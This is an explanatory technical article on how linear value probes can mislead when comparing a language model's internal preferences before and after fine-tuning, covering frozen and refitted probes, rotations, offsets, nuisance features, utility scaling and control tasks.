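# How linear value probes mislead in comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning

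## What a value probe measures and how two models are compared with it

A linear value probe is a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts how strongly the model prefers one outcome or task to another. Here, a model prefers task A to task B if it picks A more often when a prompt offers both. Researchers run such probes on a model before and after fine-tuning to find out whether the training changed what the model values or only the answers it gives. This comparison takes little compute, but its results are easy to misread.

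### Activations and fine-tuning

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through several dozen layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In the models discussed here, an activation is a few thousand numbers long. Researchers usually take it from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. A token's activation can depend on all earlier tokens but no later ones, so information about the whole prompt collects near its end, and the model generates its answer from the last position.

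Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, while preference-based fine-tuning trains it to favour the better of two candidate answers. Both kinds can adjust all of the model's weights, or they can keep those weights fixed and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. Since each layer builds on the ones below it, even a small adapter can alter the activations in every layer above.

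Researchers who have edited a model's preferences have a reason to look at its activations, because its answers alone may not show whether the preferences changed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated an assembly of citizens, collected its choices between pairs of outcomes, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to answer as the assembly did. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This result would occur if the model now ranked the outcomes differently, but also if it ranked them as before and had learned what to reply to this type of question. Mazeika and colleagues also report less political bias after the training, but they measured that through answers too.

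A model's answers can fail to reflect information in its activations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. When asked whether a German text came from a human or an AI, the models answered badly and often ranked the texts in reverse, although probes on their activations separated the two classes well. The training made these answers worse on average, but it improved answers about whether negated statements were true. Probes for the truth of those statements were at or near ceiling in every model, yet several models failed to use the information before the training, which corrected their answers. Other behaviour is not a reliable substitute for answers either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites work in which models often endorse one position and act inconsistently with it.

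Unlike questions of authorship or truth, questions about a model's preferences have no correct answers that exist independently of the model. The only labels available for a value probe are the model's own choices, which are the behaviour the probe is supposed to check. This circularity causes many of the problems in before-and-after comparisons.

### From choices to a probe

Mazeika and colleagues trained early probes of this sort and found that they were more accurate on larger models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) developed the method further in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, using two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. Their procedure has four steps.

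The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections: real chat requests, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. The model was shown two tasks at a time and chose which one to complete. According to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, the prompt tells the model to "choose one and complete it" and to begin with "Task A:" or "Task B:". Each pair is randomly ordered so that a habit of picking the first task doesn't favour any particular task.

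**Turn choices into utilities.** A utility is a number for each task, fitted so that differences between tasks predict the choices. The method comes from Mazeika and colleagues. In the simple form that the earlier report uses,

P(model picks A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where μ_A and μ_B are the two utilities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that the model picks A about 84% of the time, and a difference of 2 about 98%. (Mazeika and colleagues also give every option a variance, and divide the difference by √(σ_A² + σ_B²).) Maximum likelihood then selects the set of utilities under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Nobody needs to ask about all 18 million possible pairs. The earlier report concentrated on pairs whose estimated utilities lay close together and got by with about 15 comparisons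 per task. Three repeat runs gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the original ones, so the labels are stable, though not free of noise.

Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a fall in a task's utility from 1.3 in the original model to 0.9 in the fine-tuned one does not necessarily mean a weaker preference for the task. Gilg and colleagues therefore standardise each set of utilities before comparing average scores across sets.

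**Fit the probe.** They then gave the model each task alone, with no choice to make, and recorded one activation per task. On Gemma they took it at the end-of-turn token, the special token that closes the user's message, about halfway up the stack of layers. On Qwen they took it at the last token before the answer begins. The probe is

s = w·h + b,

where h is the activation, w the list of weights, b a constant and s the predicted utility. Ridge regression finds the w and b that minimise

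Σ(μ_i − s_i)² + α‖w‖²,

the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters a good deal. Gemma's activations have 5,376 numbers and Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, so without a penalty countless different weight vectors could match the training utilities perfectly. They used another 1,000 tasks to set the penalty's strength α, and the exact setting made little difference: across a twentyfold range of α, the correlation on those tasks stayed between 0.862 and 0.870.

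Gilg and colleagues tested the probe on the last 1,000 tasks, using utilities from a separate run of choices. The probe's scores correlated with those utilities at r ≈ 0.867 on Gemma and r ≈ 0.943 on Qwen. When they held out a whole topic at a time, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

Pearson's r measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line. It suits utilities, whose zero point and unit are arbitrary, because it ignores shifts and changes of unit. A probe with an r of 0.87 can still make many errors. In the earlier report, a probe with an r of 0.86 correctly predicted which task the model would choose in 77% of pairs.

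Many related studies predict a yes-or-no label, such as harmful or harmless, and instead report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive item scores above a randomly drawn negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5, the probe ranks items in reverse, so its scores still carry information about the label. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that flipping the sign of a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 gives one with 0.9.

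A high r shows that some weighted sum of the activation predicts the model's choices on tasks like the ones in the test. It does not show whether the model uses the information that the probe finds, because researchers train the probe separately from the model. Belinkov (2021) raises this objection in *Probing Classifiers* against stronger readings of such results, including the idea that a successful probe reveals how a model does its work. Gilg and colleagues are looking for what they call an evaluative representation, an internal record of how favourable a thing is to the model in its present context. A model might represent ice cream as good (evaluative) or as cold (descriptive). If a model usually picks maths, a probe could score well just by detecting maths problems. A high r cannot rule this out, so Gilg and colleagues add a text-only baseline and interventions on the activations.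 They claim only that a direction with these properties exists in the model, not that it is the only one.

### Three ways to compare two models

The most direct comparison uses a **frozen probe**. Researchers fit w and b on the original model, then apply them unchanged to the fine-tuned model's activations for the same tasks to test whether the probe still works. After fine-tuning, however, there are two sets of utilities, one from each model's choices. "The probe transferred" could mean that it still predicts the old utilities or that it predicts the new ones, which are very different findings.

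A **refitted probe** is trained by the same procedure on the fine-tuned model's activations. It tests whether preferences are linearly predictable in that model at all. It cannot establish that the two models encode preferences in the same way, and it adds a second variable to the comparison because the probe has changed along with the model.

Jayabahu shows how much refitting the probe can change the result. The experiment kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and varied the system prompt. Each of the 15 prompts told the model to lie to a "rival" about a secret bit and tell an "ally" the truth. Jayabahu fitted probes for the true bit on ally conversations and tested them on rival ones. A single probe, fitted on one reference prompt and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Refitting the probe for each prompt gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, and the lowest of these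 could be mistaken for a reversal in how the model represents the truth. On one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally conversations.

Running both designs is more informative than running either alone. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) on code. Their probe recovered which item a prompt had paired with which name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted during training fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The refitted probes did better on the same model, so the frozen probe had become outdated to some degree. But their accuracy fell too, and Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap between the two results does not neatly separate information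 that moved from information that disappeared.

The remaining design **compares directions**. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can compute the angle between the original model's direction and the fine-tuned model's. The cosine of that angle is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some studies replace the probe's weights with the line between the average activations of two classes, and call the angle between the two models' lines the rotation. Either angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports rotations of 17° to 35° between base models and their successors, on a test where the AUROC of a frozen probe for harmful requests changed by at most 0.027.

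The angle between two probes also needs a baseline. Gilg and colleagues refitted their Gemma probe five times, leaving out one of the five task collections each time. The utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed (r ≥ 0.931), yet the cosine between new and old weights ranged from 0.959 down to 0.705, or angles of roughly 16° to 45°. The model had not been fine-tuned. By that standard, a 40° angle between an original model's probe and a fine-tuned model's would be unremarkable.

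### False change and hidden change

Suppose fine-tuning reduces how often a model picks maths over other work from 80% to 20%. The training may have changed how the model ranks maths internally, or it may have changed only the model's replies.

Suppose fine-tuning changed only the model's reply. Internally, the model still ranks maths as high as before, but a late step in the computation now switches the answer. An accurate probe would show no change. If the probe's scores for maths drop anyway, the result is a *false change*, which is a reported change in value encoding that did not occur. A refitted probe can easily produce one here. Its labels come from the new choices, in which maths is rarely chosen, and the activations still encode whether a task is a maths problem, so the regression only has to put a negative weight on that feature. The refitted probe then predicts the new choices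 well and points in a different direction from the old one, so fine-tuning appears to have changed the value encoding when it changed only the reply.

Now suppose the training did lower the internal ranking of maths. If a frozen probe still gives maths high scores because it had only been detecting whether a problem is maths, it misses a change that occurred, which is called a *hidden change*. Someone who wanted the edit would conclude that it had failed, and someone checking for unwanted side effects would wrongly conclude that there were none.

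Errors of both kinds have four main sources. A probe may pick up a nuisance feature, such as topic, sentiment or familiar wording, that correlates with preference in the tasks used to fit it. With enough weights and few enough examples, it may fit labels that the model does not encode. It may recover information in the activations that does not affect the model's choices. Finally, fine-tuning may change the activations so that the probe's old weights no longer work, even though the activations still contain the information. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that frozen safety probes often lost accuracy after fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, and that retraining the probes recovered most of the lost accuracy.

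## Theory: what a linear score can and cannot identify

A value probe reduces an activation of several thousand numbers to a single score, s = w·h + b. Suppose fine-tuning changes a task's activation from h to h + δ. The frozen probe's score then changes by

(w·(h + δ) + b) − (w·h + b) = w·δ.

Only the component of δ along w affects the score, so fine-tuning can change an activation by any amount orthogonal to w without affecting it. Any change along w shifts the score, even if the change is unrelated to preference.

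### Offsets

Suppose a probe with direction w and a threshold of 0 scores every task the model likes at +1 and every task it dislikes at −1. Fine-tuning then adds the same vector to every activation, which lowers every score by 1.5. Liked tasks now score −0.5 and disliked tasks −2.5, so the probe labels every task as disliked. If there are equally many tasks of each kind, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing.

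But the ranking has not changed. Every liked task still scores 2 points above every disliked one, so the AUROC is still 1, and Pearson's r with the utilities is the same as before. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would wrongly report that the model had lost its preferences, and one who looked at average scores would wrongly report that it now dislikes everything. Raising b by 1.5 fully corrects the probe, and refitting the probe does this automatically.

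A fixed threshold can fail even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set the thresholds of several harm probes so that each probe caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset. With the same thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset.

AUROC and r protect against an offset only if it is the same for all tasks. If an offset lowers only the maths scores by 1.5, they drop below the scores of liked tasks on other topics. The same would happen if the model had come to value maths less, so the scores alone cannot distinguish an offset from a change in values.

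### Rotations

Fine-tuning can also change the direction in which liked and disliked tasks differ. To work out the cost, assume that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and let d′ be the distance between the two class means, measured in units of σ. Now draw one liked and one disliked task at random. The difference between their scores has mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

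AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

Assume further that the two classes form round clouds, equally wide in every direction, and that fine-tuning turns the line between their centres by an angle θ without changing its length. Seen along the old w, the centres are now closer together by a factor of cos θ, while the clouds are as wide as before. The frozen probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation. For an AUROC of 0.90 and a rotation of 30°:

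- Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28, so d′ = 1.41 × 1.28 = 1.81.
- cos 30° = 0.87, so d′ falls to 1.57.
- The new AUROC is Φ(1.57/1.41) = Φ(1.11) = 0.87.

| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUROC, starting from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A rotation that sounds large can thus reduce the probe's separation very little. Tsatsos, who derived this result, treats cos θ as a reference point and not as a model of real activations. After distillation, the frozen probes in that study kept somewhat more separation than cos θ predicts.

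Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose they have two coordinates, with a spread of 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and that the gap between the class means changes from (2, 0) to (2, 2), a rotation of 45°. Along the frozen probe w = (1, 0), the gap is still 2 and the spread is still 1, so d′ is still 2. The best new linear probe would reach a d′ of √(2²/1² + 2²/10²) = 2.01. The frozen probe does almost as well despite the rotation, because the new part of the gap lies in a direction where activations already vary a great deal across tasks.

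The angle depends on the units. If each coordinate is divided by its spread, the same gap turns by only 6°, from (2, 0) to (2, 0.2). Tsatsos rescales activations this way before comparing directions. Without rescaling, the cosines for a single pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated the result.

A frozen probe can fail completely on a model that behaves exactly as before. In the last step of a language model, an output matrix turns the final activation into one score per possible next token. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models of the same width give identical scores for every input, an invertible linear map connects their final activations, provided that the activations span the whole space and the output matrices have full rank. If the output step also adds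 a constant to each score, the map can include an offset.

Suppose one model stores (value, length) and computes its output from the first number, while another stores (length, value) and uses the second number. The two models give the same output for every prompt, but the probe (1, 0) measures value in one and length in the other. To measure value in both, the probe has to change along with the coordinates, becoming (0, 1) in the second model.

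Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so it is unlikely to swap coordinates so neatly. The theorem also implies that if training leaves the output matrix unchanged, identical output scores imply identical final activations. But value probes usually read a layer about halfway through the model, where this guarantee does not apply because later layers can compensate for a change.

### Mixtures

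Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example of a probe that ranks perfectly and still measures the wrong thing. Let T be 1 if the model likes a task and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be 1 if the model registers the task's wording as cheerful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the probe's score is

s = T + 0.5N.

Disliked tasks score 0 or 0.5, and liked tasks score 1 or 1.5. Every liked task scores higher than every disliked one, so the AUROC is 1, as it would be for s = T.

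Suppose fine-tuning makes the model register a plainly worded task as cheerful, while its liking for the task stays the same. The score rises by 0.5, half the distance between a disliked and a liked task, so a researcher would report a false change. The reverse error is also possible if T can take intermediate values. If T falls by 0.5 while N rises by 1, the score changes by −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and the fall in preference is a hidden change.

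The nuisance feature can enter the score in two ways. One is correlation in the tasks used to fit the probe. Suppose the activations contain a clean copy of N and a noisy copy of T. Scale T and N so that each has variance 1, let r be their correlation and let v be the variance of the noise. The least-squares weights for predicting T are

weight on the noisy copy of T = (1 − r²)/(1 + v − r²)

weight on N = r·v/(1 + v − r²).

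With r = 0.5 and v = 0.75, these weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so the probe computes T + 0.5N (plus noise), scaled by one half. This weighting is correct, because N helps to predict T when the direct evidence about T is noisy, as long as the correlation holds. The weight on N is zero if T and N are uncorrelated in the fitting tasks.

The other way is overlap between directions, and it can affect a probe fitted on perfectly balanced tasks. Suppose the model writes T along a unit vector u and N along a unit vector v, so that h = Tu + Nv, and that the cosine between u and v is 0.5. A probe that points along u gives

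s = T(u·u) + N(u·v) = T + 0.5N.

Klein simulated both mechanisms with artificial 256-dimensional activations. With no overlap, switching N had almost no effect on the scores of standard probes when T and N agreed in half of the training examples, but moved the scores by about 0.75 times the gap between the classes when they agreed in 90%. With balanced training data, increasing the overlap raised the effect of N by 0.83 to 0.87 times that gap, while the AUROC changed by at most 0.03. A high AUROC on held-out tasks is therefore not evidence that nuisance features leave a probe's scores unaffected.

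### Directions

Suppose a model stores the same signal twice, h = (u, u). The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical scores for every task, but the cosine between them is 0, so they look unrelated when compared by direction. Gilg and colleagues report a similar result in practice, with several probes at right angles to each other tracking preferences on tasks like those used to fit them.

Ridge regression penalises large weights, so with a light penalty it splits the weight almost equally between the two copies, near (0.5, 0.5). If fine-tuning doubles the second copy, so that h = (u, 2u), the smallest weights that still recover u are (0.2, 0.4). The refitted probe's direction differs from the original's by 18°, although both models encode exactly the same signal and each probe recovers it perfectly.

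A cosine of 1 does not guarantee agreement either, as the example with value and length shows, so anyone comparing directions also needs to compare scores.

### Utility levels

The labels cause a separate problem, because utilities have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every utility leaves every predicted choice the same. The unit is also arbitrary in the version Mazeika and colleagues use, which gives each utility a mean μ and a variance σ². Doubling every μ and every σ also leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

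The simpler formula, Φ(μ_A − μ_B), does fix the unit, but it defines that unit by how consistently the model chooses. If the rate at which a model picks A over B rises from 84% to 98%, the difference in utility doubles from 1 to 2. This could mean that the model's preference has become stronger, or just that its answers have become less random.

Because the zero point of the utilities is arbitrary, a comparison can show changes that did not occur. Suppose four tasks have utilities of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and fine-tuning raises only the last one, by 4. The utilities are now 1, 1, −1 and 3, with a mean of 1. Researchers commonly set the mean of each model's utilities to zero, which turns the new values into 0, 0, −2 and 2. The first three tasks each appear to have lost a point, although the model chooses among them exactly as before.

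A probe refitted after fine-tuning learns to reproduce the new utilities, including their arbitrary zero. A frozen probe keeps the original model's units, but offsets in the activations can still shift its scores. Comparing differences or ranks within each model is safer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* does this by taking strongly and weakly preferred outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of the same fitted ranking, so the absolute level does not affect the comparison.

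### Recovering the old preferences

If a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model's activations predicts the original model's utilities very well, that does not by itself show that the model still has its old preferences despite its new answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) gives an argument that applies here, although it concerns grammar rather than values.

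They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Their argument rests on the data-processing inequality, which states that computing something from a variable can never add information about a label. An activation is computed from the text, so it cannot contain more information about the label than the text does. If no two texts produce the same activation, the text can also be worked out from the activation, so both contain the same amount of information about the label.

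For value probes, the argument runs as follows:

1. The original model's utilities are already on record, so each task text has exactly one old utility. The old utility is a function of the text.
2. If the fine-tuned model gives different activations to different tasks, some function recovers the text from the activation.
3. Applying the first function after the second gives the old utility exactly.

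This argument does not depend on what the fine-tuned model prefers. It applies equally to an unrelated model that never had the old preferences, as long as that model encodes the text. The new utilities are also a function of the text, so a strong enough probe could recover them from the original model's activations. That would not show that the original model already had the new preferences.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe reveals facts about language rather than about the representation, but they conceded that some representations make information easier to extract than others. Their own results illustrate this. In theory, the activations of BERT, an early language model, contain at least as much information about parts of speech as simple word vectors do. Yet in six of eleven languages, their probes extracted slightly less from BERT because the training data was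 limited.

The main reply, *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), builds on this concession. It points out that an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. The paper therefore measures usable information, which is how well the best probe from a chosen family, such as the linear probes, can predict the label. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a model computes. Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1 at random and the label is their product. A linear probe given only a and b does no better than chance, but once a layer has computed ab, a linear probe can predict the label perfectly. On this view, a successful linear probe reveals something about what the model has already computed.

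Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to predict labels from activations. In their setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, while a receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, repeating this until the receiver has every label. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, the probe learns to do so early and the total message is short. In one test, a probe predicted real part-of-speech tags with 93.7% accuracy and randomly assigned tags with 96.3%. Judged by accuracy, the random tags were better encoded, but their message took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real tags.

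*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information in a way that accounts for limited data. This measure does not obey the data-processing inequality, so computation can increase it.

These replies answer the claim that linear probes can never tell us anything about a model, but they don't show that the utilities a probe recovers after fine-tuning have survived it. If the original model assigned high utility to maths and low utility to fiction, its utilities are close to a label for the topic, which a linear probe can easily read from any capable model. The probe would therefore recover the old utilities even from a model that now assigns low utility to maths.

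It is more informative to ask what the activations add to something already known. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline B together with the activation, and another on B with zeros in place of the activation, and take the difference in performance:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Here B could be the old utilities and the label the new ones. Suppose the new utilities equal the old ones plus an unrelated change, with variances of 1 and 0.25, and that the activations contain only the change. The old utilities alone explain 80% of the variance in the new ones, and the activations alone explain 20%. A direct comparison would score the activations 60 points below the baseline, while the conditional method measures the 20 points they add to it. Hewitt and colleagues found a real case in RoBERTa, where part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. Only the part already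 available from the input layer was fading, and the rest persisted much deeper into the network.

This kind of gain still needs to be compared with the original model. If the change is just a bonus for maths, the original activations will predict it too, because they also encode the topic.

Ravulapalli and Chadha describe a related mistake, which is to assume that information was lost before the output whenever a probe finds the right answer and the model gives the wrong one. Let Z be 0 or 1, and suppose the model's scores for its two possible answers are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always gives the first answer and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the activations can be right every time, but the second score is also enough to determine Z. Similarly, a model that always answers "fiction" may still give "maths" a higher probability when it prefers the maths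 task than when it doesn't, and this difference is visible in the output probabilities without an internal probe.

### Crossing the probes with the utilities

A before-and-after study can test each kind of probe against the utilities of each model. The table describes four such tests, all on the fine-tuned model's activations. In the bottom row, the researcher trains a separate new probe for each set of utilities.

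| | Old utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen probe** | A high correlation fits an internal ranking that has not changed. It also fits a probe that only reads topic or wording. | A high correlation fits an internal ranking that changed along the old direction. It also fits a nuisance feature that moved with the new choices, or new utilities that resemble the old ones. |
| **Refitted probe** | A high correlation means the old ranking is linearly recoverable, either because the model kept it or because task content predicts it. | A high correlation means the new ranking is linearly recoverable, either because the model adopted it or because task content predicts the new replies. |

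A probe fitted before fine-tuning and then frozen can separate cases that a refitted probe's accuracy cannot. Suppose a model's choices reverse completely, so that every new utility is the negative of the old one. If only the replies changed, the activations are the same as before. The frozen probe's scores then correlate at +1 with the old utilities and −1 with the new ones, and a probe refitted to the new utilities points in the opposite direction to the old one. If the internal ranking itself reversed along the old direction, the frozen probe's scores correlate at −1 with the old utilities and +1 with the new ones, and the refitted probe points in the same direction as the old one. The refitted probe predicts the new utilities perfectly in both cases. Interpreting a reversed probe direction as a reversal of values would give the wrong answer in both.

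Most fine-tuning changes preferences less drastically, so the old and new utilities remain correlated. A frozen probe has to beat this correlation, ρ, to show that it follows the new preferences. A frozen probe that reproduced the old utilities exactly would correlate with the new ones at ρ. If it correlates with the old utilities at a, and its errors are unrelated to the new utilities, it will correlate with the new ones at a × ρ. With a = 0.87 and ρ = 0.80, this correlation is 0.70. Reporting that the probe "transfers with r = 0.70" would sound encouraging even though the probe had picked up nothing about the new preferences beyond what they share with the old ones.

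Gilg and colleagues use this baseline when they apply a probe fitted on a model's default assistant character to other characters. In the most striking case, they prompted Gemma to play an evil character whose utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. The assistant probe's scores on the evil character's activations correlated with that character's utilities at +0.243. They also tested eleven characters fine-tuned into Llama-3.1-8B. The assistant probe beat the baseline for all eleven, but only when they chose the best layer separately for each character.

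A probe can beat ρ even if its scores did not follow the change in utilities. Suppose the old utilities were the sum of two unrelated parts of equal variance, one for the topic and one for everything else, and fine-tuning removed the second part. The correlation between old and new utilities, ρ, is then 0.71. A frozen probe that reads only the topic correlates perfectly with the new utilities and so beats ρ, although none of its scores changed. To check for this, a researcher can also apply the frozen probe to the original model's activations and correlate those scores with the new utilities. The comparison suggests a change inside the model only if the correlation is higher when the probe is applied to the fine-tuned model's activations.

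Measurement noise can also give a probe a small advantage over the baseline. Repeat runs on Gemma correlated at 0.94. If the runs are equally noisy, each correlates with the underlying utilities at √0.94, or about 0.97. A probe that had averaged out the noise could then reach 0.97 against a baseline of 0.94, even if the model had not changed.

With these checks in place, if the frozen probe still predicts the old utilities and predicts the new ones no better on the fine-tuned activations than on the original ones, either the training changed only the replies or the probe was measuring task content all along. Tasks that keep the content fixed while the model's preference varies can separate these explanations. If instead the probe predicts the new utilities better on the fine-tuned activations, something represented along w changed with the choices, which could be the model's valuation or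 a correlated nuisance feature.

If the frozen probe fails on both sets of utilities while refitted probes succeed, its weights no longer fit the model's activations. The coordinates may have moved while the preferences stayed the same, or the model may encode new preferences along a new direction. ρ helps distinguish these cases, because if the old and new utilities are nearly identical, the preferences changed little. Gilg and colleagues found almost no transfer in either direction between Qwen's default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. That result alone does not show whether the sadist's preferences use a different direction or the training only displaced the old one.

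If the refitted probes fail too, the layer may no longer represent the preferences linearly, or the new utilities may be too noisy for any probe to predict. Collecting the fine-tuned model's choices a second time and checking whether they yield similar utilities would test the second explanation.

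## Control tasks and text-only baselines

A value probe can score well by memorising labels or by detecting topics that correlate with the model's preferences. Researchers estimate the effect of memorisation with a control task, which trains the probe on the same activations with random labels. They estimate the effect of topic with a text-only baseline, which predicts the original labels from the words of the input or from another model's embedding of them.

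### Random labels for words

The control task comes from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, an early language model. Simple classifiers could read the part of speech of each word from its activations with high accuracy. This could mean that ELMo encodes parts of speech, or that the classifiers had learned a list in which "dog" is a noun and "ran" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang separated these explanations as follows:

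1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how common the tags are.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Test it on new sentences, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

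No rule connects a word to its random tag, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It can then predict tags in new sentences because most of the words in them also appeared in training. The difference in step 4 is the probe's selectivity.

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but far better at memorising the random ones. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same network did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

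Some restrictions on the probe made it more selective. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but did not reliably increase selectivity.

In Hewitt and Liang's tests on ELMo, a linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer (97.2%) than from the second (96.6%). But the probe also learned random tags more easily from the first layer, so its selectivity was lower there, at 26.0 compared with 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe predict the real tags too. Probe accuracy can mislead in the same way when comparing an original model with a fine-tuned one.

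### Shuffling utilities

A control for a value probe needs a different design, because tasks do not recur across the training and test sets as words do. If a researcher shuffles the utilities among all tasks and refits the probe, nothing it memorises about the training tasks will help on the test tasks. Its test correlation will therefore be close to 0, and its selectivity will be close to the original r. This shuffle can expose an error in how the researcher split the data, but it provides little evidence about what the probe reads.

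A more informative control needs a property that training and test tasks share, such as the topic. To measure how easily a probe can recognise topics, the researcher can draw one random utility for each topic and give it to all tasks on that topic. Shuffling the real utilities among tasks on the same topic instead measures how well the probe can predict preferences from the topic alone.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both controls on a different problem, with position in the text playing the part of the topic. They let a model reason in writing, copied single activations from that reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer came out right. A linear probe then predicted this outcome from the copied activation. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed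 more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating the position. The average AUROCs over 25 reasoning tasks were:

| Labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Both controls beat guessing, so the activations do contain some information about position, but it explains only a small part of the probe's performance. These results are averages, and they varied by task. On Llama, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 for multistep arithmetic and 0.773 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With one random label per position, it was about 0.75 and 0.55. Multistep arithmetic therefore had the higher AUROC but the lower selectivity, 0.132 against 0.219 for GSM8K.

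Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each control probe the same penalty on large weights as the corresponding real probe. A value probe's control should do the same, because a penalty tuned on random labels would tend to shrink the weights towards zero and hide how much the real probe could have memorised.

Suppose the topic explains half of the variance in a model's utilities. A probe that reads only the topic can at best predict each topic's average, so it correlates with the real utilities at √0.5, or 0.71. A control that shuffles utilities within topics doesn't change the averages, so the probe correlates with the shuffled utilities at 0.71 too. If the real probe reaches 0.87, its selectivity is 0.16. This is a larger gain than it looks, because the real probe explains 76% of the variance, which is 26 points more than the topic explains, out of a possible 50.

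The shuffle controls only for topic. If the model prefers short tasks within every topic, a probe that detects length will beat the control. Shuffling among tasks of the same topic and similar length would catch this, but the groups would be smaller.

### Control scores depend on the model

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a model cannot encode random labels, so only the probe can learn them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity, it should have been the same on both. A linear probe correctly predicted 48.75% of the random labels from the trained model and 35.76% from the copy. A neural-network probe predicted 69.58% and 45.71%.

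So control accuracy also depends on how clearly the activations identify the word. The ELMo results had already suggested this, since the same linear probe learned about 71% of the random tags on one layer and 65% on the other.

This dependence can even reverse a ranking of methods. Li and colleagues proposed training a short prefix, a set of artificial tokens placed before the text, that gets the language model itself to output the tag. The prefix had the lowest selectivity of the three methods they tried, 19.80 points against 40.81 for the linear probe. On the copy with random weights, however, it predicted only 13.14% of the real tags, barely more than the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe predicted 38.84%. The prefix was therefore the best of the three when judged by how little a method can learn without a trained model.

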